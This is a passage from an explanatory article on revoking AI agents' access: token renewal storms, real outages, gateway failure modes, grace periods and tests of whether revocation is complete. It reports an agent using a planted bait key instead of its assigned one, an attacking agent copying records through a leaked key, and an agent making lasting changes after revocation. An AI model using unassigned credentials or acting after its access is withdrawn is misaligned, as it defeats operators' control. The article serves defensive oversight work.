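The average agent waits ten seconds, so at two calls a second the agents miss about 200,000 calls in total.

This assumes that each agent asks once and waits its turn. If every agent without a token retries each second, the issuer receives 10,000 requests in the first second, 9,500 in the next, and so on, for a total of 105,000. Refusing requests also takes work. If a refusal takes a tenth as much as a renewal, refusing 10,000 requests a second uses as much capacity as 1,000 renewals. The issuer can handle only 500 renewals a second, so it may never catch up.

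Something similar happened at AWS in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a program that checked whether its network settings were the newest, was delayed, and then overwrote newer ones. This was another time-of-check to time-of-use error, and it made a database unreachable for more than two and a half hours. One system that depended on the database held a lease on each physical server and had to renew it every few minutes. It could not do so during the outage, so the leases began to expire.

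When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., the system tried to restore all the leases at once. The work took so long that leases timed out before it finished, adding more work to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 they began limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines to clear their queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again. Customers' running programs continued throughout, because AWS needed a lease only to make changes, such as starting a new virtual machine.

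Expired credentials caused a longer delay in Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service. When machines couldn't refresh their credentials, an automatic repair process tried to replace the machines, but AWS couldn't start new ones. AWS restored service to the last affected customers more than 25 hours after the database had recovered.

The usual remedy is for each agent to wait a random time before it renews. If 10,000 agents spread their requests over a minute, the issuer receives about 167 a second, a third of what it can handle. But the average agent then waits 30 seconds instead of ten, and the agents miss 600,000 calls instead of 200,000. Agents whose requests fail should also wait a longer, partly random time after each failure. Google's Service Control, which checks requests to the company's cloud services, did not space out its retries this way during an outage in June 2025. ITPro's *Google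 pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the restarting programs overloaded the systems they depended on, and that the overload took another two hours and 40 minutes to resolve.

The rush can also repeat. If the issuer gives out 10,000 tokens within 20 seconds and each lasts 15 minutes, they will all expire within 20 seconds of each other. Random lifetimes like Microsoft's prevent this.

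### Approvals and the DigiCert deadline

Software can renew a token in milliseconds, but a person can't review an agent's task that fast. If 2% of the 10,000 grants need a fresh approval that takes one minute, one reviewer needs 200 minutes. Ten reviewers need 20 minutes, if the company can find ten people who understand the tasks. One reviewer who spends ten seconds on each request finishes in 33 minutes, but with 200 similar requests waiting, that person will clearly be tempted to stop reading them. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to intervene in an agent's work while it is running, and approving requests without reading them hardly achieves that.

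The company can avoid many of these requests by storing approvals separately from tokens. If a manager has approved build 512 and nothing about that approval has changed, the agent can use the approval with its new token. But the operator must then also check whether the incident affected the approvals. If an attacker has been using the manager's account, the operator must revoke the approvals made from it too.

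DigiCert had to sort urgent cases by hand during a mass revocation in July 2024. The company issues certificates, signed files that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. It discovered that it had left an underscore out of one of its checks on who controlled a domain name, and industry rules required it to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours.

According to DigiCert's incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker (Rowley, 2024), the company notified customers on the evening of 29 July. The next day, one customer obtained a court order forbidding the revocation, and others warned of harm to critical infrastructure. Less than an hour after the order, DigiCert extended the deadline for all customers to as much as 120 hours.

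DigiCert then tried to separate customers who needed more time from those who didn't. It had intended to refuse all extensions, so it had kept no record of who had a good reason. By 1 August, requests for exceptions had overwhelmed the staff. DigiCert gave up sorting them and postponed the remaining revocations to 3 August, except where a customer had finished replacing its certificates. It revoked 83,267 certificates in five days instead of one. DigiCert (2024) expected the public revocation records to take up to four more hours to show the change.

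Many customers had missed the warning, and some thought the email was a phishing attempt. Most replaced certificates by hand, and even some with automated systems couldn't do it in 24 hours. A commenter on the report argued that DigiCert should have revoked everything first and told customers afterwards. That would have met the deadline but cut off services that nobody had prepared for the change. Revoking without warning is easier to justify when keys have been stolen than when the fault is a missing underscore.

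A company that runs agents can decide in advance which tasks must not stop suddenly and who may grant an exception. DigiCert tried to work this out after the deadline had started to run.

### When the gateway loses contact with the issuer

An outage forces a different choice, because a gateway that can't reach the issuer must risk either accepting revoked grants or refusing valid ones. Suppose the gateway has received nothing from the issuer since noon. An operator may have cancelled the billing agents' grants at 12:01, or nobody may have revoked anything. The gateway has received the same messages in both cases, so it has to make the same decision in both. Better software can't remove this choice, but the company can choose differently for different actions.

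Whether a gateway should fail open or fail closed depends on how likely a revocation is and how much harm a wrong decision would do. Suppose the connection fails for ten minutes, but agents can still renew their tokens. A gateway that fails closed refuses about 240,000 calls. If it fails open and the company has revoked the grants of one customer's four agents, those agents can make at most 4,800 calls. If the chance of such a revocation in any ten minutes is one in 1,000, the gateway accepts fewer than five revoked calls per outage on average. Failing closed is then worthwhile only if accepting a revoked call does at least about 50,000 times as much harm as refusing a valid one.

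That may be true of deleting a customer's database, but hardly of running a test. The calculation also depends on outages and revocations being unrelated. An attacker who can cut the gateway's connection may do so just when the company tries to revoke a stolen token, which would make failing open much more dangerous.

Failing closed only for serious actions, as He and Yu propose, avoids most of the interruption. If one call in 100 is a deployment and the gateway refuses only deployments during the outage, it blocks 2,400 calls instead of 240,000. While the connection is working, the gateway can look up the current epoch at every deployment, which takes four lookups a second instead of 400. However, somebody has to classify the actions correctly, and even reading a file can do lasting harm if the file is confidential.

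Entra, Microsoft's login service, enforces some access checks during an outage and relaxes others. A backup system can issue new tokens to people who have used the same application on the same device in the last three days. It refuses new sessions and people whose access Microsoft knows to have ended since their last login. But when it can't recheck a rule, it normally relies on the earlier result, so someone whose access depends on being an administrator can keep it because they were one at their last login. An organisation can turn this off for a particular rule, though Microsoft recommends leaving it on.

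The backup system doesn't cover programs registered with Entra as ordinary service principals, which are identities for software that manages its own credentials. If an agent of this type can't renew its token during an outage, it has to stop when the token expires, so a longer-lived token lets it keep working for longer. In an example from Microsoft, a program with a 24-hour token tries to renew it after 12 hours and can work for another 12 if the renewal fails. With a 15-minute token, also renewed halfway through, the program would have seven and a half minutes left.

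### Grace periods

A company can avoid interrupting valid agents by accepting tokens from the previous epoch for a short time after an advance. The gateway tells each agent that its token is out of date, and the agent renews while continuing to work. This grace period adds directly to the exposure window. If it lasts $g$ seconds from when the gateway applies the new value, the earlier limit for a gateway that fails closed becomes

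$$W = \min(p + d + g,\; R),$$

where $p$ is the polling interval, $d$ the delivery delay and $R$ the time left until the token expires. The table again uses a five-second interval and a one-second delay. It assumes that 10,000 agents renew at random times during the grace period, and that the operator wants to stop four of them.

| Grace period | Old grants work for at most | Extra calls by the four agents | Renewals per second |
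|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6 seconds | 0 | All at once |
| 20 seconds | 26 seconds | 160 | 500 |
| 1 minute | 66 seconds | 480 | 167 |
| 5 minutes | 306 seconds | 2,400 | 33 |

A one-minute grace period seems reasonable for a routine change, such as a new limit on what agents may install, but it also gives anyone holding a stolen token another minute to use it. If the operator knows which tokens are bad, the issuer can put them on a revocation list, which has no grace period, and let the others change over gradually. Then only bad tokens that nobody has identified remain usable for the extra minute.

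In an emergency, the issuer can also advance the counter by two. A gateway that moves from 7 to 9 allows the grace period only for tokens marked 8. No such tokens exist, so the gateway immediately refuses all the old tokens, including those marked 7.

### Half-finished work

Revoking an agent's access in the middle of a job can leave the work half done, and a new token doesn't repair it. For example, a billing agent may lose access after moving half of a customer's program to a new database library, leaving a version that doesn't run. If agents save checkpoints regularly, another agent can continue from the latest one or restore the last working version.

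An agent that spends five seconds saving a checkpoint every five minutes uses about 2% of its time on saving and loses two and a half minutes of work on average when someone revokes its access. Saving every minute reduces the average loss to 30 seconds but takes about 8% of the agent's time.

The company could instead let agents reach their next checkpoint before their access ends. That saves the work, but if checkpoints are five minutes apart, it can add five minutes to the exposure window, as a grace period would. A misbehaving agent could also avoid reaching a checkpoint to keep its access, so the wait needs a fixed limit. It is safer to leave the cleanup to a separate program whose own permissions only let it restore earlier versions.

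Another compromise is to revoke write access immediately but let agents keep reading for a while. They can then finish an analysis or report their progress, and reading leaves no changes to undo. This would work for an agent that has been deleting invoices by mistake, but not against the Drift thieves, who needed only read access to copy data.

### When the alarm is wrong

A company may want software to revoke access, since no person can react in a second. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested this by planting a false key in a mock records service, where an attacker might look for a leaked one. Any program that used the key lost access for 15 minutes. Legitimate users should have no reason to touch it.

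In one of Ghifiardi's tests, the legitimate agent ran on a small language model, Qwen3.5 4B, and already had the correct key in its instructions. It still opened the page with the bait, used the key it found there instead, and lost its access. In a test with another model, the legitimate agent saw the bait but did not use it. Ghifiardi ran each test once, so the results don't show how often a legitimate agent would lose its access this way.

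He counts the revocation as a false alarm because the agent was there to do a legitimate job. That is fair, but the alarm did detect the agent using a credential that nobody had assigned to it, and an operator would probably want to know.

In a separate test with 60 sessions, automatic revocation triggered by bait identified the attacker but gave no measurable protection beyond fixing the leak. An attacking agent copied the protected records in all 20 sessions where the service leaked a real key. It copied them in none of the 20 sessions where Ghifiardi removed the leak, and in none of the 20 where he replaced the leak with bait. The system revoked the agent's access in 19 of the bait sessions.

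Ghifiardi recommends responses that are limited in scope and easy to reverse. If each of the company's 200 agents sets off one false alarm every 1,000 days, the company has 73 false alarms a year. Stopping one agent for 15 minutes per alarm would lose about 18 hours of agents' work a year, while stopping all 200 would lose 3,650 hours. An automatic alarm should therefore stop only the agent that caused it, and a person should decide whether to advance the company-wide counter.

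### Continuous access evaluation

Microsoft first tried shortening token lifetimes, but says this made its services less reliable for users without eliminating the risks. It then adopted continuous access evaluation, which combines long-lived tokens with early notices. Applications that support it can get tokens that last up to 28 hours, while others get tokens that last one hour by default.

When an administrator disables an account, Entra sends a notice to services such as Exchange, which handles email. The next time an application presents a token for that account, the service refuses it, even if it hasn't expired, and sends the application back to Entra, which checks the conditions again and may ask the user to log in. Other events that trigger a notice include a password change, an administrator revoking the user's refresh tokens, and signs that an account is at high risk.

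Microsoft says a notice may take up to 15 minutes to take effect, while limits on network location apply instantly. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the German security company ERNW, found that SharePoint and Teams usually refused revoked tokens within 10 to 40 seconds, and that Exchange often took up to five minutes. ERNW measured each combination of service and event only three times, so its figures are rough.

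Coverage is a bigger weakness than speed. Of the 740 Microsoft-owned services that ERNW could check, 33 supported the system, and only seven of those issued the longer tokens. Even when a service supports the system, using it is optional for the application. Unless the organisation has tied refresh tokens to particular devices, someone who steals one can therefore request an ordinary access token, which the notices don't affect.

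Missed notices matter more with long tokens. When someone revokes access at a random moment, an ordinary token has 37.5 minutes left on average, and a 28-hour token has 14 hours. Suppose notices that arrive take five minutes. If $f$ is the fraction of revocations that never reach the service, the average exposure in minutes is

$$5(1 - f) + 840f.$$

This exceeds 37.5 minutes once $f$ is above about 4%. Some changes will almost certainly count as missed because they aren't on Microsoft's list of events. Microsoft says that removing someone from a group can take up to a day to take effect, and advises administrators to revoke the person's sessions if the change is urgent. ERNW recommends a setting that requires regular logins, which also returns token lifetimes to 60 to 90 minutes. An organisation that uses this setting gets early notices without the long-lived tokens, but loses some protection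 against outages.

Reversing a mistake can also be slow. If an administrator disables an account and immediately enables it again, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change, and Exchange takes 35 to 40.

The system covers agents less fully than people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it covers programs with their own identities only when they call Microsoft Graph, the company's general interface to its data. Their access ends when the identity is disabled, deleted or found to be at high risk. An administrator can trigger the last of these by marking the identity as compromised (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals*, 2026). Microsoft (2025) has extended the system to Azure DevOps, which hosts code, but an agent that changes code there under its own identity would still keep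 its access until its token expired.

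## How can an operator tell that a revocation is complete?

An operator who cancels the billing agents' task may see four messages: token revoked, event delivered, task cancelled, process ended. All four can be true while a job that one of the agents queued is still waiting to rewrite the customer's invoices.

### Four messages that look like success

| Message | What it shows | What may still happen |
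|---|---|---|
| Token revoked | The issuer processed the request | Gateways may not know yet, and other tokens or jobs may no longer depend on this one |
| Event delivered | A receiver checked and stored the notice | The gateways behind the receiver may still accept the token |
| Task cancelled | The service running the task accepted or attempted the cancellation | Work already under way may finish |
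| Process ended | One process stopped | Jobs and tokens it left with other services may still work |

According to Curity, which makes login software, OAuth's revocation service returns the same success code whether it has revoked a token or doesn't recognise it. An operator who pastes in only half a token will therefore see a success message while the token still works.

"Event delivered" refers to the notices an issuer sends to other services. The delivery standard is *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, Jones and colleagues, 2020). Under this standard, a receiver checks that a notice is genuine, stores it and immediately replies with the code 202, "Accepted". The receiver should leave further processing until after the reply so that the sender isn't kept waiting. The sender may therefore get confirmation before any gateway has changed its behaviour. Backman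 and colleagues also point out that these notices are not commands, and that receivers are free to ignore those that don't interest them.

Cancelling a task is also only a request. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* gives two examples: the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which agents use to give each other tasks. In both, a service can acknowledge a cancellation while some of the underlying work continues.

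### Six stages, from the issuer's record to the absence of effects

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has put a signed notice in its queue |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the notice |
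| C4 | Every gateway has stored the instruction to refuse the grant and has sent a receipt |
| C5 | No call under the revoked grant has taken effect during a set period |

Let $G$ be the set of gateways that might accept the grant. The revocation is complete if

$$C0 \;\land\; \bigwedge_{g \in G} \bigl(C4(g) \land C5(g)\bigr).$$

The operator needs to establish both C4 and C5. Even when C4 holds, a call already queued behind the gateway, like the deployment of build 512, can still take effect, and C5 may hold only because no agent made a call. To establish C5, the operator has to check the files or database records themselves, not the gateway's replies.

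The result covers only the gateways, calls and period that the operator listed beforehand. If the operator left a gateway off the list, nobody will notice that its receipt is missing.

Liu and colleagues prove that evidence up to C3 is not enough to determine whether a revocation is complete. Suppose a receiver stores a notice and passes it on, and every gateway refuses the agent's calls. In a second case, the receiver stores the same notice but loses its connection to one gateway, and a call takes effect there. The evidence up to C3 is identical in both cases, so a program that has only this evidence must give the same answer in both. Answering "complete" would be wrong in the second case, but a program that always answers "not complete" can never confirm a successful revocation.

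The proof allows an exception if the operator can rely on how the gateways behave when they receive nothing. If every gateway polls the epoch counter every five seconds and fails closed, as in the earlier example, the operator can rely on the six-second limit without any receipts. But that conclusion is wrong if somebody has set even one gateway to fail open.

Receipts are safer, and with an epoch counter they require no additional messages, because each gateway's next poll can include the value it currently applies. The issuer can then check within 11 seconds whether every gateway on its list has moved from 7 to 8.

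Liu and colleagues wrote a program that collects the evidence for C4 and C5. Once it records a forbidden effect, a late receipt from the gateway can't change the verdict back to "complete". They compared it with simpler rules on eight prepared cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. Treating C3 as completion wrongly confirmed the other seven, and treating C4 as completion wrongly confirmed five. The program classified all eight correctly, but the correct answers came from the same definition it implements.

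Recording the outcomes of 10,000 calls for this check took about ten seconds, and the company's agents make that many calls in 25 seconds. Liu and colleagues suggest recording the outcomes in batches.

### An experiment with 16 machines

Liu and colleagues tested whether a stored notice can hide a failure in running software, using 16 machines in Amazon's cloud, including eight gateways. The login server Keycloak sent revocation notices to two receivers, A and B, each responsible for four gateways. A network rule could cut receiver B off from its gateways without affecting any other connection.

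Each phase of the experiment ended a login session in Keycloak and then sent 225 calls through the gateways. Every accepted call created a file or a database row, and the experiment counted these directly in storage.

| Phase | Receiver B | Receipts from B's gateways | Calls that took effect |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Normal | Acknowledged and stored the notice | 4 of 4 | 0 of 225 |
| B cut off from its gateways | Acknowledged and stored the notice | 0 of 4 | 112 of 225 |
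| Connection restored | Still had the notice and passed it on | 4 of 4 | 0 of 225 |

They repeated this in 30 blocks, then in another 30 on a second set of 16 machines, and got the same numbers every time.

Liu and colleagues had assigned 112 of the 225 calls to receiver B's gateways before the experiment began, so 112 calls were bound to get through once those gateways missed the notice. If they had cut off one gateway instead of four, about 28 calls would have got through. The experiment therefore shows that this failure can occur and that the sender gets no sign of it, but not how often it occurs in practice. Liu and colleagues also wrote the receivers and gateways themselves, and Keycloak's feature for sending such notices is still experimental.

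Restoring the connection solved the problem here because receiver B had kept the notice. If B had lost it, Keycloak would not have sent it again, because it had marked the notice as delivered. Receivers can also poll Keycloak for notices, but not for ones they have already acknowledged. A repair therefore has to start from a gateway whose receipt is missing, such as one that still reports epoch 7.

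### The same failure with a live agent

The 225 calls came from a fixed list, but an agent may respond to a refusal by trying another tool or giving up. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model, on ten tasks with files and databases. They revoked its access just after its first tool call and let it keep running.

| | Gateway applied the revocation | Gateway didn't receive it |
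|---|---:|---:|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with further calls | 17 | 18 |
| Further calls | 31 | 344 |
| Accepted calls | 0 | 344 |
| Lasting effects | 0 | 145 |

The difference between 31 and 344 calls probably arose because agents stopped soon after a refusal. Fewer than half of the accepted calls changed anything, and two of the 18 agents that kept calling changed nothing. The agent completed only four tasks across all 60 runs, including 20 without a revocation. The test shows that leftover access can lead a live agent to make real changes, but a more capable model might make more or fewer.

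### A repair method that exceeded its budget

Liu and colleagues also simulated ten ways of distributing revocations to 1,000 gateways, after setting limits on overhead and errors. One method sent notices directly to gateways and let them get any they missed from each other. The table compares this method with regular polling of a shared revocation log when some gateways miss the direct notice.

| Gateways without the direct notice | Method | Revoked calls accepted per gateway | Messages per gateway |
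|---|---|---:|---:|
| 20% | Notices with repair | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| 20% | Log polling | 50.5 | 6.0 |
| 50% | Notices with repair | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| 50% | Log polling | 50.5 | 6.0 |

The repair method exceeded the limit of 8.1 messages per gateway when half of the gateways missed the notice, which counts against the claim that it would work within the budget at every level of failure. But the limit was a choice, and an operator might be glad to send three or four more messages to prevent 49 revoked calls.

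Expiry after 60 seconds also failed the comparison, because the criteria required a record showing that each gateway had received the revocation, and an expiring token produces no such record. This matters if an operator has to prove to a customer that access has ended, though it may not if the operator only needs access to end.

### When work has spread to other services

The six stages work best if the operator can list the gateways and calls, which is difficult when agents have left jobs with outside services. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang use "root" to mean a source of authority, such as the customer's approval of the database migration. They define "root-scoped quiescence" as a state in which a withdrawn root can no longer cause any new protected effect.

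Suppose a remote worker program has authority from two roots, A and B. It uses its authority under A to queue a job and reserve an action with an outside service. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the token that started it and sees the local process exit. But the queue has already accepted the job, so the worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a lasting change. Shutting down the worker would prevent this, but would also stop its legitimate work under B.

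Zhu and Wang propose a procedure that ends only the work under A:

1. The issuer advances root A's epoch, for example from 7 to 8, and grants nothing more under 7. In the same transaction, it saves a list of the services to check and of the messages that programs have sent under 7.
2. Each service blocks work under epoch 7 at the point where it would take effect. It also writes a receipt for each action that it accepted before the block and that was still open.
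3. The services account for every message on the list. Either a known recipient has accepted it, or a service has refused it or enforced its expiry.
4. If a job has a sufficient, current justification under B, a service may switch it to B explicitly. The job must stay the same, and its possible effects can't become wider.
5. A verifier checks all this evidence and returns a verdict.

The messages need separate attention because asking each service whether it has any work left can miss a job. One service may report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and another may report an empty incoming queue just before it accepts that message. Both reports are true, yet the job survives. Comparing the number of messages sent and received isn't enough either, because a duplicate can make up for a lost one. Each message therefore has its own identifier. If $L$ is the saved list, $S$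 the messages that services report having sent and $F$ those with a final outcome, the verifier requires

$$S = L = F,$$

with every message appearing exactly once.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Quiescent | The evidence is complete, and root A's old epoch can cause no new effect at the listed services |
| Not quiescent | The verifier has found work that could still take effect, or an effect that the block should have stopped |
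| Indeterminate | Some evidence is missing or contradictory, but the verifier has found no definite failure |

Waiting longer doesn't turn "indeterminate" into "quiescent". If an outside service offers no way to list old jobs, block them or confirm how they ended, the verdict stays indeterminate however many times the operator asks. This is a serious practical limit for agents that use such services. Even a verdict of "quiescent" doesn't mean that earlier effects have been undone or that the task is finished.

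### What the 17 test cases showed

Zhu and Wang tested their program on 17 cases. In seven of them, a worker had already scheduled an action when the operator tried to stop it.

| What the operator did | Cases | Late action |
|---|---:|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted |
| Advanced the epoch, without a block at the service | 1 | Accepted |
| Advanced the epoch and installed the block | 2 | Refused |
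| Did both, followed by a restart or a request from a process with old data | 2 | Refused |

In the case without a block, the action got through for the same reason as build 512. The other ten cases included missing evidence, messages in transit and attempts to reuse old records. All 17 cases produced the results that Zhu and Wang had specified. A separately written checker gave the same results and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered to hide an error.

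These tests show that the program follows its rules, but no outside service took part. The effects were entries in a local file, and names such as "queue" described roles in the test, not real products. Zhu and Wang ran the comparison with cancellation, but they reasoned about token revocation and process exit without running those comparisons. The tests don't show whether a real email provider or payment service could supply the necessary receipts.

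### What the standards report as completion

Operators who use several companies' services need a common way to exchange such information. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which publishes login standards, approved final versions of three specifications for this in September 2025. The foundation says final versions can't change, so any new kind of confirmation needs a new version or a separate specification.

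One of the three, the Shared Signals Framework, covers how services exchange security notices. Services can also use it to agree on which notices to send and to verify the connection (Tulshibagwale, 2025, *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*). That check can show that notices reach the receiver, but not that a gateway has acted on one.

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the notices. A "session revoked" notice identifies the session and, optionally, the time of the revocation. None of the eight types of notice confirms that every gateway now refuses the session, but a "session presented" notice could reveal a failure. A service sends one when it sees a session in use. If its time is after the revocation, somebody was still presenting the session, and the operator could check whether the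 service had accepted it. Receiving no such notice would not prove that the revocation was complete.

*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2026), a draft from February 2026, lists what products must support to work together. It requires tests of the connection and a way to read its status, but not receipts from gateways. At an OpenID Foundation meeting the same month, members discussed letting a receiver ask for the current status of a person or device, and one noted that there was no way to do this yet (*WG Meeting*, 2026).

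*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) describes a more direct request, in which a security tool or login service asks an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens. A successful reply, code 204, means the revocation has begun. The issuer must revoke the refresh tokens and make the user log in again before it issues new ones. It should also revoke access tokens, but doesn't have to, because that may be impossible with self-contained tokens. If the billing agents' tokens belonged to such a user, the operator could receive a 204 at noon and the agents could keep working until 12:11.

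The issuer may later send the tool a "session revoked" notice to confirm that it has revoked all the tokens. This is better evidence than the 204, but the notice is optional and covers only the issuer's own work. The issuer can send it without receipts from the gateways or a check for effects. Parecki's draft also has no formal standing. Its latest revision, from February 2026, expired in August.

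### A test that operators can run themselves

An operator can find out more by revoking a test grant and trying to use it. Lane (2026), in *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works*, recommends such a test, which he takes from an essay by Michał Piszczek. For the maintenance company, it could work as follows:

1. The operator lists every gateway and every other route to the customers' repositories, including queues and connections that stay open.
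2. The issuer creates a test grant with its own epoch counter, which allows only numbered entries in a test repository. It also creates a second grant, the control, which nobody will revoke.
3. A test program checks that both grants work through every gateway. It then uses the test grant to start a helper, exchange a token and queue an entry for later.
4. The operator revokes the test grant and records the time.
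5. The program keeps calling every gateway with both grants, ten times a second, even after a gateway has started refusing. It also tries the helper's token and the exchanged token, and attempts to renew the test grant.
6. For each gateway, the program records the last call that it accepted. It reads the time of the last entry from the repository itself.

Let $t_r$ be the time of the revocation, $a_g$ the time of the last accepted call at gateway $g$, and $f_g$ the time of the last effect of a call through that gateway. The two results are

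$$\max_g a_g - t_r \quad \text{and} \quad \max_g f_g - t_r.$$

The first figure is the exposure window, measured to within a tenth of a second at this rate of calls. The second also includes delays after the gateway's check. An average across gateways would hide the slowest one, and an attacker needs only that one.

Suppose the operator revokes the test grant at noon and gets these results:

| Gateway | Last accepted call | Last effect | Likely explanation |
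|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12:00:04 | 12:00:04 | The revocation worked |
| 2 | 12:00:05 | 12:04:00 | A queued job ran without another check |
| 3 | Still accepting at 12:30 | Still writing at 12:30 | The new epoch never arrived |

The test grant has to last longer than the test. A 15-minute token would have expired at 12:15, and when gateway 3 began refusing calls, the operator might have thought the revocation had worked. The control grant is needed because a refusal can have other causes too. If a gateway refuses both grants, it may be out of order, or the revocation may have cancelled too much.

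The program also needs to call each gateway directly, because many companies put a load balancer in front that sends each call to one of several gateways. If the load balancer chooses at random among eight gateways and one of them has missed the revocation, there is about a 26% chance that none of ten calls will reach that gateway. It takes 35 calls to bring the chance below 1%.

One successful run does little to rule out rare failures. If one revocation in 100 failed, 300 runs in a row would all succeed only about 5% of the time. At one run an hour, 300 runs take twelve and a half days. Lane advises repeating the test while delaying or dropping notices, restarting a service, setting a clock wrong or disconnecting the store of revocations. The operator should also cut a receiver off from its gateways, as Liu and colleagues did, and check what the company's control screen shows. If it shows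 "revoked" while new entries are still appearing in the test repository, the screen needs fixing as well.
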